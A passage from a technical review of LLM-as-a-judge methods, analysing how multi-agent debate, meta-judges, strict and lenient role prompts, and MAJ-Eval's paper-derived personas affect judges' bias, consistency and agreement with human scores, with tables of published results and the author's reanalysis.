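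Some parts of M-MAD are still hand-made, including the instruction to lean towards "minor" and the worked examples. The published examples contain apparent copying mistakes. One marks "merchants" as awkward in a sentence about abducted children, and another marks the German word "wird", but neither sentence contains the marked word. Example quality can affect performance. When Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 examples based on lower-quality annotations, its F1 fell to 37.0, compared with 39.3 with no examples.

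## Whether debate reduces or spreads the judges' biases

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how debate affects four biases in judges. After one exchange with a critic, judges changed their verdicts more often in response to features that should not matter, such as the order of the answers. Proponents of debate hope for the opposite, that several perspectives will cancel out the biases of any single judge. A meta-judge, which reads several independent judgments before deciding, stayed about as stable as a single judge. The study is a good reason not to rely on debate to reduce bias, but its measure can't distinguish growing bias from growing instability.

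### Two ways to combine judges

The debate version uses two of ChatEval's roles, the General Public and the Critic, with reworded prompts. The General Public agent scores two answers from 1 to 10 and gives its reasons. The Critic then looks for weaknesses in that evaluation and gives its own scores, and Ma and colleagues encouraged it to give different ones. The General Public agent responds by revising or keeping its scores. After three rounds, the General Public agent's last scores decide the winner, and equal scores count as a tie. Unlike in ChatEval, the Critic has no vote.

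The meta-judge version builds on earlier work that used models to check other models' judgments. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) had three agents score each judgment on seven criteria, such as logical soundness, and kept only those that scored above 4.5 out of 5. On questions with checkable answers, about 62% of the original judgments were right, compared with about 77% of those that passed, though such a filter leaves the rejected cases without a verdict.

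In Ma and colleagues' meta-judge method, two to four models first judge the answers independently. The meta-judge then reads these judgments in random order and always returns a judgment, either the one it selects as best or one it writes itself.

### Inducing a bias

The tests come from Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*. Each one makes a single change to the prompt, and every agent sees the changed version:

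| Bias | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Position | Swap the two answers |
| Verbosity | Replace the second answer with a padded version |
| Bandwagon | Add a line claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Chain of thought | Tell the agents to solve the question themselves before comparing the answers |

The measure is the consistency rate, the share of N pairs of answers for which the verdict y stays the same after the change:

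CR = (1/N) Σ 1(yᵢ = yᵢ′)

The test data were 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, and 439 pairs that Ye and colleagues had drawn from collections of preferred and rejected answers. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller reasoning model. They tested nine pairings of judge and critic, including each model with a copy of itself.

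### One debate, in both orders

In one of the paper's examples, both agents run on GPT-4o mini. The question asks for a Python program that sorts ten words alphabetically to form a sentence. One answer sorts the words and joins them with spaces. The other uses more complicated code that also tries to capitalise the words, and it joins them with commas. The table gives the General Public agent's scores, with the simpler answer's score first in each cell.

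| | Plain answer shown first | Elaborate answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 8–4 | 6–4 |
| After round 1 | 7–3 | 5–5 |
| After round 2 | 8–4 | 4–5 |
| After round 3 | 5–2 | 4–5 |

Before the debate, the judge preferred the plain answer in both orders. When the elaborate answer came first, the Critic argued that the attempt at capitalisation deserved some credit. The judge accepted this, moved to a tie, and then reversed its verdict. The Critic eventually made a similar point in the other order, but the judge kept its preference. The verdicts on this pair of answers therefore count as consistent before the debate and inconsistent after it.

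In both debates, all the agents also missed a plain error in the first answer. According to the answer, its program prints "United" before "States", but the program would print "States" first.

### Before and after the first exchange

Averaging the published results over the nine pairings and both datasets gives the following shares of changed verdicts:

| Bias | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
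|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 21.9% | 31.3% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Verbosity | 25.9% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.1% |
| Bandwagon | 26.8% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| Chain of thought | 16.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% | 27.3% |

The first exchange made verdicts less consistent in all 72 combinations of pairing, dataset and bias. Further rounds made almost no difference.

The choice of critic had a large effect. With R1-Distilled-Qwen as the judge on MT-Bench, swapping the order of the answers changed 22.8% of verdicts before debate. After one round, this rose to 24.6% with Llama as the critic and 40.6% with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent single judge on that test, so a model that judges consistently can still make another judge less consistent when it acts as the critic.

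### More bias, or less stability?

A debate gives a verdict more chances to change for any reason. Suppose the Critic talks the judge out of its verdict in a share q of debates, regardless of the order of the answers. The probability that this happens in exactly one of two debates is f = 2q(1 − q). If a share d of verdicts differed between the two orders before debate, the share afterwards, leaving ties aside, is

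d′ = d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f

With d = 21.9% and q = 9.2%, d′ is 31.3%, the same as the average after round 1. A critic that changed the judge's verdict in one debate in eleven, with no preference for either position, could explain the whole increase in measured position bias. That rate is not implausible, since the models Kim and Khashabi tested changed 45% of their right answers when they read a rebuttal.

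Ye and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by also sending their single judges the same prompt twice. With no bias added, between 7.5% and 14.4% of verdicts on the 439 pairs changed. Ma and colleagues did not include this baseline. Their temperature setting of 0.01, compared with 0.7 for Ye and colleagues, removes most random variation, but even a harmless change of wording can alter the course of a long debate. A better control would add an irrelevant sentence and count how many verdicts change. Lukassen and colleagues did something similar for single judges, using a note that identified an answer's author as a software engineer.

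The results give the instability explanation some support. The largest increase came from the instruction to reason step by step, which doesn't favor either answer. Ye and colleagues assessed that instruction by accuracy, and most of their judges improved, so some of the changed verdicts may be corrections. The smallest increase came from the claim about majority opinion, even though conformity is the bias that agents would seem most likely to reinforce in each other.

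The consistency rate also ignores the direction and size of a change. A judge that marks an answer down for padding looks just as biased as one that rewards it, and moving from a narrow win to a tie counts as much as a complete reversal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates these last two cases. When its four single judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs of summaries. Position bias can therefore still be large, even though Lukassen and colleagues found little of it in five newer models.

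### Results for the meta-judge

Three of the models served as meta-judges. For each, the table gives the share of verdicts that changed when it judged alone and when it read all four models' judgments, again averaged over both datasets.

| Bias | Alone | Selecting a judgment | Writing a new judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19.1% | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Verbosity | 25.6% | 27.0% | 25.4% |
| Bandwagon | 25.5% | 27.7% | 26.6% |
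| Chain of thought | 14.8% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Position bias fell slightly, and the other biases stayed about the same or rose a little. Ma and colleagues write that producing a new judgment reduces bias more than selecting an existing one. But over all pool sizes, the two modes differed by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The four-model pool has an advantage over a debate between two agents because it draws on more judgments and more varied models. Pools of two are a fairer comparison. With these, the meta-judge was about 2 points less consistent than a single judge, while debate reduced consistency by 4 to 11 points, depending on the bias. The number of judgments therefore explains only part of the difference.

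### A critic without position bias

Ma and colleagues also tried a debiased agent. They used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect on it. They applied it to Qwen1.5-32B, an older model, and used the result as the critic. The table shows how many verdicts changed when the answers swapped places:

| Judge and dataset | No debate | Copy of the judge as critic, round 3 | PINE critic, round 3 |
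|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, MT-Bench | 20.7% | 35.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 439 pairs | 20.7% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 18.6% | 27.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 439 pairs | 17.7% | 31.0% | 21.2% |

The PINE critic did far less harm than a copy of the judge, and in three of the four cases the debate was more consistent than the judge alone. Consistency also improved with every round, unlike in the ordinary debates. This is the study's most encouraging result for debate, because it suggests that a critic can make a judge more consistent as well as less.

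However, the paper doesn't test a debate that uses the same Qwen model without PINE. An older model may write less persuasive criticism, so the judge would change fewer of its first verdicts. That could explain why consistency stayed near the single judge's level, but it less easily explains why GPT-4o mini's consistency rose above that level.

Adding PINE, the debiased agent, to the pool of four did not help the meta-judge overall. The change in position consistency ranged from −5.3 to +3.9 points, with an average close to zero. Meta-judges that had to select a judgment chose PINE's less often than chance. They evidently did not detect that it was free of position bias, and Ma and colleagues suspect that they favored more compelling explanations.

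### How a shared error can spread

If debate does amplify bias, it is probably because agents present their biased judgments to each other as arguments. Suppose one of three judges prefers an answer only because it is longer. The other two can outvote it if they all judge independently. But in a debate, that judge writes that the longer answer is "more comprehensive", and the others may accept this as a reason, especially if they already slightly prefer longer answers.

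The bandwagon example in Ma and colleagues' paper shows what this might look like. The judge first says that the answer with the alleged majority behind it has a clearer timeline, and adds that this is probably why most people favored it. Its later messages repeat the point about the timeline but no longer mention the majority, so someone who read only those would see an ordinary argument about quality. However, the paper does not show the same debate without the majority claim, so it is unclear whether the judge would have preferred that answer anyway.

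Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gives a mathematical account of how a small bias can grow. The model comes from the physics of magnets. Let m be the panel's average opinion, from −1 (all prefer answer B) to 1 (all prefer answer A). In its simplest form, the next round's opinion is

m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)]

where J is the strength of the agents' conformity, h is their own bias towards A, and β is high when their choices contain little randomness. If βh is 0.1, about 55% of agents choose A before they see any other opinion. With strong conformity (βJ = 2), that share grows to 65%, 80% and 93% over the next three rounds, and settles at about 98%. With weak conformity (βJ = 0.5), it never exceeds about 60%. The turning point for large groups is βJ = 1, and small panels show a more gradual version of it.

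Okawa tested this with panels of six identical judges on MT-Bench, measuring how much they favored answers from their own model. At low temperatures, the panels reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds and agreed less with human labels. More randomness reduced the effect, as did mixing agents with different temperatures. In a simpler task, mixing different base models also weakened the consensus. Ma and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, low enough that one would expect judges with a shared bias to converge on it quickly.

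Conformity can also correct errors, if agents with wrong answers give in more easily than agents with right ones. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026). After a model had chosen an answer, they showed it one solution supporting that answer and two supporting its strongest rival. The model abandoned 59.8% of its wrong choices but only 19.1% of its right ones. Much of this 40.7-point gap has little to do with conformity, since the gap was already 32.5 points when the model answered the same prompt again. The result may also not hold for judgments of open-ended text, because a flaw in a mathematical argument is easier to check than a claim that an answer is clearer.

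A meta-judge also reads other models' biased judgments as arguments, yet its verdicts stayed nearly as consistent as a single judge's. Reading those judgments therefore can't by itself explain the loss of consistency in debate. Repeated exchange can't be the main cause either, because nearly all of the loss came in the first round.

The Critic's role is therefore a likely cause of the increase in bias. Its prompt requires at least two critical points about every evaluation, even a sound one, and a meta-judge faces no such opponent. Okawa's panels had no expert roles and still converged on a bias, so a critic isn't necessary for bias to spread. Ma and colleagues ran no debate with neutral prompts and no independent vote among the same judges, so their results can't show how much of the increase comes from the role and how much from the exchange between judges.

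## Strict and lenient judges: a controlled test of role prompts

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) found that a panel pairing a strict judge with a lenient one can score texts less accurately than a single judge with no role. The experiment also included a debate with neutral prompts, which Ma and colleagues' study of bias lacked. Two agents with the same neutral prompt came closer to the human scores than two with opposed roles, although ChatEval's results had suggested that diverse roles help. Song and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the strict role. This explains the level of the scores well but the ranking of the essays poorly.

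### Separating the roles from the discussion

The test data are 600 Korean essays, 100 on each of six topics, and 700 news summaries from SummEval. Two trained raters had scored each essay for content, organisation and expression, and the summaries have human ratings on SummEval's four dimensions. Song and colleagues ran every condition with six base models: GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and two of Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B).

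In the strict-lenient debate, one model plays both roles. The strict judge's prompt for essays tells it to assume the essay has flaws, and to give no more than 3 out of 5 on a criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge's prompt tells it to give at least 3 unless a flaw is obvious, and to consider a 4 even for work with some weaknesses. The two score the text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and may revise their own, for four rounds. The result is the average of their last scores.

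The other conditions each leave something out:

| Condition | Setup | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | One judge with no role | Baseline |
| Strict judge alone | The strict prompt, no discussion | Effect of the strict prompt |
| Lenient judge alone | The lenient prompt, no discussion | Effect of the lenient prompt |
| Neutral debate | Two agents with the same neutral prompt | Effect of discussion without opposed roles |
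| Strict-lenient debate | Two agents with opposed prompts | Effect of opposed roles, compared with neutral debate |
| Hidden-score debate | Opposed prompts, but agents read only each other's reasons | Effect of seeing the other agent's numbers |

Comparing the single judge with the neutral debate does not isolate the effect of discussion, because their prompts also differ. The single judge is warned against giving high scores too easily, while the neutral agents are asked for both strengths and weaknesses.

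Like ChatEval's identical agents, the neutral agents run on one model at a temperature of 0, so they should have little to discuss. Some of their changes may come from the request to reconsider. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using multiple-choice questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed. When each agent was asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Song and colleagues did not run a similar control, with a lone judge revising its own scores for four rounds.

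### What happened to the scores

The table shows averages over the six models. Error is RMSE, and the correlation is Spearman's.

| Condition | Essays: error | Essays: correlation | Essays: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: correlation | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | – | 3.486 | – | – | 4.285 |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
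| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.572 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.228 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |
| Strict-lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
| Hidden-score debate | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |

Song and colleagues treat the lenient judge as a supplementary test. Among the five main conditions, the single judge did best on both measures and both tasks. On essays, error was 0.644 with the single judge, 0.733 with neutral debate and 0.935 with strict-lenient debate. On summaries, neutral debate did about as well as the single judge (p = 0.32), while strict-lenient debate was clearly worse (p < 0.0001). These tests treat the six models as fixed, so they provide little evidence about how other models would behave.

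There is strong evidence that the strict role makes the level of the scores less accurate. The strict prompt alone raised the error by 0.33 on essays and 0.20 on summaries. Discussion with a lenient partner reversed only a small part of that increase on essays and about a third of it on summaries.

### The strict judge prevails

If the two roles had equal influence, the debate should end near the midpoint of the scores they give alone. That midpoint is 3.15 on essays, but the debate ended at 2.90. On summaries, it ended at 3.83 instead of 3.95. With S and L as the mean scores of the strict and lenient judges alone, and C as the mean after debate, the strict judge's share of the influence is

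w = (L − C) / (L − S)

Equal influence would give 0.5. The result is 0.80 for essays and 0.71 for summaries.

If each agent started at the score its prompt produced in a judge working alone, the lenient judge moved much further than the strict one. On essays, the agents' final scores differed by only 0.18 points on average, so both must have finished close to 2.9. The lenient judge would have come down by about 0.6 points and the strict judge gone up by little more than 0.1. On summaries, the lenient judge would have come down by about 0.4 and the strict judge again gone up by little more than 0.1.

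Part of the shortfall on essays may come from revising rather than from the roles, since neutral debate also ended 0.10 points below the single judge there. Revising can't explain the shortfall on summaries, where neutral debate ended slightly above the single judge.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the debate's scores falling below the midpoint. In the essay revision prompts, the strict judge "may raise" a score that was too harsh, while the lenient judge is instructed to lower any score it gave without evidence. The summary revision prompts are more even, with one judge instructed to raise scores and the other to lower them. The shortfall was 0.25 points on essays and 0.12 on summaries, which fits this explanation, but two tasks are too few to confirm it.

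Another possibility is that some roles make an agent less likely to change its verdict. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, ran ChatEval discussions between two General Public agents on the 80 questions from ChatEval's main test. They changed only the second agent's label, to "Judge", "Expert" or another title suggesting authority. With DeepSeek R1, the second agent's first verdict matched the first agent's opening verdict in 94% of cases under the original labels, but in only 80% to 88% under the new ones. By the fourth turn, the first agent agreed with the second agent's original verdict in at least 96% of cases under every label. Choi and colleagues conclude that the agent with authority gains influence by keeping its position while the other gives way. A strict judge that must reject any strength it can't verify could gain influence in the same way, but no one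 has tested that directly.

Song and colleagues also gave the two roles to different models. When Gemma 3 27B was strict and Qwen3.5-9B lenient, the error on essays was 0.746. With the roles reversed, it was 1.143, higher than the 1.077 when Qwen3.5-9B played both roles. In this pair, the error seems to have depended mostly on the strict model. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B did not follow this pattern. Their error was slightly lower when the 12B model was strict (0.639) than when the 27B model was (0.690), although the 12B model did much worse than the 27B model when each played both roles. No mixed panel did better than Gemma 3 27B working alone.

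### How strong is the lenient prompt?

Song and colleagues write that the lenient prompt shifted scores only about a tenth as much as the strict one. They measured both shifts from the human mean, which is the wrong starting point for the effect of a prompt. Suppose a judge scores everything half a point too low, and a lenient prompt raises all its scores by exactly half a point. Measured from the human mean, the shift would be zero, even though the prompt had changed every score. The effect of a prompt is the difference from the same judge without it:

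| Measured from | Essays: strict | Essays: lenient | Summaries: strict | Summaries: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (as published) | −0.75 | +0.09 | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Single judge's mean | −0.61 | +0.23 | −0.26 | +0.29 |

On essays, the lenient prompt's effect was more than a third as large as the strict prompt's. On summaries, the two effects were about equal, with the lenient prompt's slightly larger.

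The recalculation doesn't affect the evidence that the strict judge prevails, because the comparison with the midpoint gives the same result from any starting point. But it changes the explanation for summaries, where the strict prompt had no more effect than the lenient one when each was used alone. The strict judge's advantage there must have arisen during the discussion.

The single judge is an imperfect baseline on summaries because its prompt describes it as a "strict and consistent evaluator". If that phrase lowered its scores, the table overstates the lenient prompt's effect and understates the strict one's. Measured against the neutral debate's mean instead, the effects are −0.29 for the strict prompt and +0.26 for the lenient one, still similar in size. Song and colleagues argue that the wording biases the comparison against their own conclusion, since a stricter baseline should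 be less accurate. Their argument is reasonable for error, because the single judge already scored summaries 0.35 points too low.

### Ranking is a different problem

On essays, the strict prompt lowered the scores but hardly affected their correlation with human scores, which went from 0.504 to 0.499 (p = 0.54). Neutral debate lowered the correlation to 0.451 and strict-lenient debate lowered it to 0.424, so about two-thirds of the total loss occurred in a debate without opposed roles. For ranking essays, the discussion or the repeated revision did more harm than the opposed roles, although Song and colleagues describe role asymmetry as the most consistent source of the poorer results.

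Summaries show the opposite pattern. Neutral debate lowered the correlation by only 0.011, and opposed roles lowered it by a further 0.038.

These averages depend on a few models. On essays, nearly all of the loss under neutral debate came from Gemma 3 4B, whose correlation fell from 0.409 to 0.274, and Gemma 3 12B, whose correlation fell from 0.554 to 0.397. The other four models changed by 0.024 or less. The further loss from adding strict and lenient roles came from GPT-4o mini, whose correlation was 0.493 in neutral debate and 0.315 with the roles. If that model were excluded, the average correlation would be slightly higher with the roles than in neutral debate.

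### Some panels did as well as a single judge

The errors of individual models vary just as much:

| Base model | Essays: single | Essays: neutral debate | Essays: strict-lenient | Summaries: single | Summaries: neutral debate | Summaries: strict-lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.518 | 0.537 | 1.207 | 1.093 | 1.310 | 1.664 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.429 | 0.469 |
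| Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 | 1.035 | 0.922 | 0.575 | 0.461 | 0.490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.526 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.640 | 0.814 | 1.077 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.938 | 0.864 | 1.281 | 0.799 | 0.734 | 0.969 |

Qwen3.5-27B had a lower error and slightly higher correlations in neutral debate than alone on both tasks. It also had the highest correlation in the study, 0.612, in strict-lenient debate on summaries, despite a large error. On essays, Gemma 3 27B had practically the same error in strict-lenient debate as alone (p = 0.85), and a slightly lower one in neutral debate.

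Neutral debate had a lower error than the single judge in five of the twelve combinations of model and task. GPT-4o mini strongly affects the averages for summaries. Over the other five models, the mean error is 0.600 for the single judge, 0.562 for neutral debate and 0.643 for strict-lenient debate. Debate with opposed roles still has a higher error than neutral debate, but neutral debate has a lower error than the single judge.

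Changes from round to round help to explain the differences. On essays, the average score of the Gemma 3 27B panel stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human mean of 3.49, while the average fell from 3.08 to 2.45 for GPT-4o mini's panel and from 2.76 to 2.32 for Qwen3.5-27B's. Agreement within a panel is a poor sign of accuracy. The two Gemma 3 4B agents stayed about 0.6 points apart, yet their average remained close to the human one. The gap between the Qwen3.5-9B agents shrank from 1.00 to 0.09 after a single exchange, but they agreed on a score far below the human one.

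### Hiding the scores makes matters worse

Song and colleagues considered anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have seen, as another explanation for the poor results. If agents did the same, exchanging scores could pull them towards a shared but wrong value. In the hidden-score debate, the researchers therefore replaced every number with a placeholder, so agents read only each other's reasons.

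Hiding the scores raised the average error from 0.935 to 1.040 on essays and from 0.813 to 0.994 on summaries. The final gap between the agents roughly doubled on essays, from 0.18 to 0.39, and nearly tripled on summaries, from 0.08 to 0.22. Seeing the scores apparently helped the agents coordinate, and anchoring can't be the main cause of the harm.

When scores were hidden, the panel's final mean scores were 2.767 on essays and 3.667 on summaries, almost the same as the strict judge's alone (2.733 and 3.672). The lenient judge's influence on the average had almost disappeared, which Song and colleagues do not discuss. A possible reason is that a list of faults seems worse without a score. An agent that reads three objections and a score of 3 can tell that its partner rated the text as average, whereas the objections alone might suggest a 2.

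In the test on summaries, however, the placeholder replaced all numbers in the agents' reasons, not just scores. If an agent's reason was that a summary gave the wrong date or number of victims, the placeholder hid those figures from the other agent. Some of the extra error may therefore come from lost evidence.

The effect also differed between models. Hiding the scores slightly reduced the error on essays for GPT-4o mini (from 1.207 to 1.152) and Qwen3.5-27B (from 1.281 to 1.227). For Gemma 3 12B, it cut the correlation on essays from 0.444 to 0.173.

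### Why the lenient judge had the lowest error

The lenient judge working alone had a lower error than any other condition, including the single judge, on both tasks. But it ranked the texts less accurately than the single judge. Song and colleagues suspect that its lower error comes from calibration, since the human scores were high and the single judge's were too low.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, offer a simple way to check this. Let Δ be the distance of a judge's mean score from the human mean, and D the shift that a new prompt causes. The change in the distance is

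A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

When A is negative, the prompt moves the judge closer to the human level. For the lenient prompt, A is −0.06 on essays and −0.29 on summaries. The prompt reduced the error more on summaries (by 0.18) than on essays (by 0.06), as the calibration account predicts.

By the same reasoning, strictness should help a judge that is too generous. Zhang and Li found such a case when they varied the politeness of prompts for judging search results. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave scores 0.54 points too high on a scale from 0 to 3. Both very rude and very polite prompts made it stricter, and its kappa with human labels rose from 0.43 to 0.48. The strict role thus did harm in Song and colleagues' experiment partly because their judges were already too severe.

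A designer can correct a judge's severity without assigning it a role. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The most severe model averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient 30 above, though all twelve models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli then estimated each judge's average deviation from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. This reduced the average error from 191 to 160 points, or to 167 when only ten essays were used for the estimate. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how a judge ranks the essays, whereas the lenient prompt lowered the correlation on both of Song and colleagues' tasks.

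### How far the result extends

The experiment tests one pair of roles, which differ only in severity. The strict and lenient judges look for the same things but disagree about how much they matter, whereas a nurse and a general reader might notice different errors in a medical summary. The result is therefore evidence against roles that push scores in a set direction, but much weaker evidence against personas with different knowledge or interests.

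Some of the error on essays may come from converting the human scores to the judges' scale. The human raters scored content out of 25 and the other two criteria out of 10, and Song and colleagues rescaled these marks proportionally to a maximum of 5. A 7 out of 10 becomes 3.5, which is halfway between "average" (3) and "good" (4) on the judges' scale, but the rater may not have meant that. The conversion does not affect the correlations. The published prompts for the revision rounds also omit the definitions of the five scores, which could let scores drift in any of the debates.

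All six models are modest in size by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may respond less to roles. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave strict and lenient personas to small models that judged whether answers were right or wrong. When the models had to reply at once, the lenient persona cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6%, but that of the stronger Qwen3-14B by only 0.1 points. However, those judges had a reference answer to check against, and without one a capable model may be more affected by its role. In Song and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-27B was the best single judge at ranking summaries, yet the strict prompt alone raised its error on essays from 0.938 to 1.472.

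Newer models also differ in severity before they receive any role. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports leniency rates on one group of close cases ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Longer, more detailed prompts also made judges stricter, lowering the leniency rate from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one. A persona that never mentions strictness might therefore lower a panel's scores by adding detail to the prompt.

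## MAJ-Eval: personas drawn from research papers

MAJ-Eval takes its personas from published research on the people who will use a text, so the panel's designer does not have to invent them. Unlike Song and colleagues' strict and lenient judges, its agents are meant to represent people with different concerns, such as parents, teachers and clinicians.

*Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, which introduced MAJ-Eval in July 2025, criticizes earlier panels on two grounds. One team may write a "teacher" persona that checks grammar while another writes one that values engagement, so neither can reproduce the other's results. A dimension written for one task, such as clinical consistency, may also be meaningless for another. The figures below come from the July 2025 version. The ACL version, published a year later, has the same abstract and length (28 pages), so large changes to the results are unlikely, though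 individual figures may differ.

### From a paper to a panel

The researchers supply a description of the task and a few papers about it. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A language model reads each paper and lists its stakeholders, meaning the kinds of people with an interest in the text. Each entry has the form s = (n, c, V), where n is a name such as "parents", c is a description, and V is a set of pairs. Each pair joins a dimension to the evidence for it in the paper.
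2. The model merges similar stakeholders into groups and removes duplicate dimensions. For example, education-technology developers who want usable systems and AI developers who want robust ones become "system developers".
3. For each remaining dimension v, with its evidence e, the model writes a persona p = M(c, v, e). A persona has five attributes: demographic details, the dimension, a specialty, psychological traits and social relationships.
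4. Each persona becomes an agent, which scores the text alone.
5. The agents in each group debate. A coordinator chooses the next speaker and gives priority to unresolved disagreements. An agent leaves the debate by declaring that it has no more comments and giving a final score.
6. An aggregator summarises the arguments and averages the scores, and the group results combine into one.

Teachers and parents therefore debate only within their own groups. If the two groups want different things from a children's book, their views are combined only in the average. That average also depends on how the model grouped the stakeholders. On the medical task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced six groups, three of which were clinicians, emergency physicians and "interdisciplinary clinicians". If the groups count equally, doctors account for half of the average because the model did not merge their three groups.

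### A father, a teacher and a question about hay

For the storybook task, the developers chose three papers, including *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025), which draws on the views of children, parents and education experts. One of the three papers reports that AI tools often answered children's questions in a "serious and professional" way that children found hard to understand. From this the model derived the dimension that questions should suit a child's cognitive level, and it wrote a matching persona of a father who wants questions his preschool daughter can follow. The model seems to have invented the detail that he also draws on his restaurant experience to explain complex ideas.

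The paper does not print this father's score for any text. It does print one for a teacher persona, Emma Watson, aged 27, whose dimension is a preference for simple "what" questions. She and two other teachers judged this pair:

> what do you use to cut hay? a mower.

Emma gave it 5 out of 5 because short, direct questions work best at this age. The other two gave it 4 because they wanted proper capital letters, a more conversational tone and a follow-up question. The group's average was 4.33, close to the human average of 4.56, while G-Eval and ChatEval both gave 3. Emma's score can be traced directly to her persona, as the method is meant to allow.

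But all three teachers missed that the question confuses a worker with a machine. In the story, the mowers are people. A rich neighbor hires them all, and the poor one "could not hire a single man". The teachers praised the pair for linking the mowers to knowledge about farming tools. The human raters evidently did not mind the error much either, so it did not reduce the panel's agreement with them.

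Some of the evidence behind the personas is also thin. One dimension attributed to parents is that questions should stay grounded in the story but add real-world knowledge. The model copied this dimension from the researchers' task description and cited that description as evidence. The human raters scored almost the same quality, under the name "contextual consistency", so this persona had partly been given the raters' criteria.

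### Results on children's stories

The first test used 70 question-answer pairs from the StorySparkQA dataset. GPT-4 had written the pairs for children aged 3 to 6, and experts had rated each one on four dimensions. The baselines included ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words numerically instead of matching them exactly. ChatEval ran with its default personas. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

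| Evaluator | Overall | Grammar | Answer relevancy | Contextual consistency | Educational appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| G-Eval, Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| G-Eval, Claude | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ChatEval, GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
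| ChatEval, Qwen3-235B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ChatEval, Claude | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| MAJ-Eval, Qwen3-235B | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| MAJ-Eval, Claude | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

MAJ-Eval leads on overall quality, reaching 0.47 against G-Eval's 0.31 when both use Claude as the base model. Its largest gain over the best baseline was on educational appropriateness, where one would most expect teacher and parent personas to help.

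Judging by the published examples, each agent gives a single overall score, with no separate score for grammar. The correlations by dimension then measure how well that one score tracks each human rating, which helps explain why MAJ-Eval did worse on grammar than even ROUGE-L. The developers reply that stakeholder agents put educational value ahead of grammar, as people in those roles tend to do, and they recommend older metrics or a single judge for checking surface quality. That advice is sensible, but a user who needs both kinds of judgment has to run two evaluators.

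The results for individual groups only partly fit the idea of stakeholder expertise. With Claude, the teachers alone matched the full panel at 0.47, but the AI developers reached 0.42, while the parents and the agents playing small children both reached 0.41. With Qwen, the early childhood educators (0.42) and parents (0.40) were well ahead of the AI developers (0.27).

### Results on medical summaries

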